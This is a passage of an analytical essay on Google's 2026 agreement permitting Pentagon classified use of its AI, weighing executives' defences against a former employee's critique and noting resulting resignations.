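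On the available evidence, Google could probably have obtained OpenAI's sentence on surveillance, because the Pentagon had already agreed to it and Google was in a position to insist. A binding limit on lawful uses of autonomous weapons was much less likely. No supplier is known to have won one after the January policy, and Anthropic lost its contracts while trying to keep one. Audits of classified use were even less likely. If Google considered those protections essential, its realistic alternative in April was to turn down classified work.

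### The defences from Walker and Hassabis

Kent Walker defended the agreement in his newsletter to staff on the day of the signing, saying that Google supported a consensus in the field on the lawful use of AI. One can reasonably argue that if every supplier accepts the same standard, no single company's executives decide what the military may do, and elected officials remain responsible for those decisions.

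But the Pentagon had helped produce that consensus by demanding the standard from every company and excluding the one that refused. Agreement under those conditions is poor evidence of what people in the field believe. Even Walker's colleagues were divided, as the employees' letter to Pichai showed. The consensus also doesn't explain why Google accepted weaker wording on surveillance than OpenAI, which was also part of it.

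Hassabis's reported defences concern Google's military work in general more than the wording of the April agreement. He has argued that Google needs to work with governments so that democratic values prevail. Turner replies that a company can help democracies without agreeing to everything an administration demands, for example by supplying AI for some uses but not others. That is a fair answer to the general argument, though the Pentagon had made permission for all lawful uses a condition of classified work.

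After Google removed its bans on weapons and surveillance in 2025, Hassabis told an interviewer that "nothing's changed about our principles". Turner considers this plainly false, since Hassabis had announced the changes himself. Hassabis may have meant that Google still weighs benefits against harms, as it did under the 2018 principles. If so, he left out the most important difference, the removal of those bans.

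Hassabis has also explained why he prefers personal influence to formal guarantees. When he sold DeepMind to Google in 2014, he obtained a promise that Google would not use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. He later sought a more independent board, but Google refused. He told his biographer that he then put his energy into "creating real trust", and wanted a seat "at the table" when safety decisions arose. He doubted that a governance board would do the right thing in a crisis.

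Turner agrees that a board might fail, but points out that an executive faces the same pressure with less transparency, and has shares and friendships at stake. He asks what Hassabis achieved from his seat, given that the April agreement contains no binding limit. Turner admits that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. Outsiders cannot tell, because such influence leaves no public record. That is a disadvantage of relying on this influence, which Turner's yearly report would have partly addressed.

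### Resignations

Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026. He says that after Google signed, he could no longer do any work there. He had already been thinking about leaving, but believes he would have stayed a few more months without the deal. He has not joined another AI company.

The only other person he knows of who resigned over the agreement is René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security, who said that "management has lost its moral compass". Mayrhofer was due to work his notice until August.

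Jeff Dean had also left Google by early August. No public information connects his departure to the Pentagon deal, as Turner himself acknowledges.
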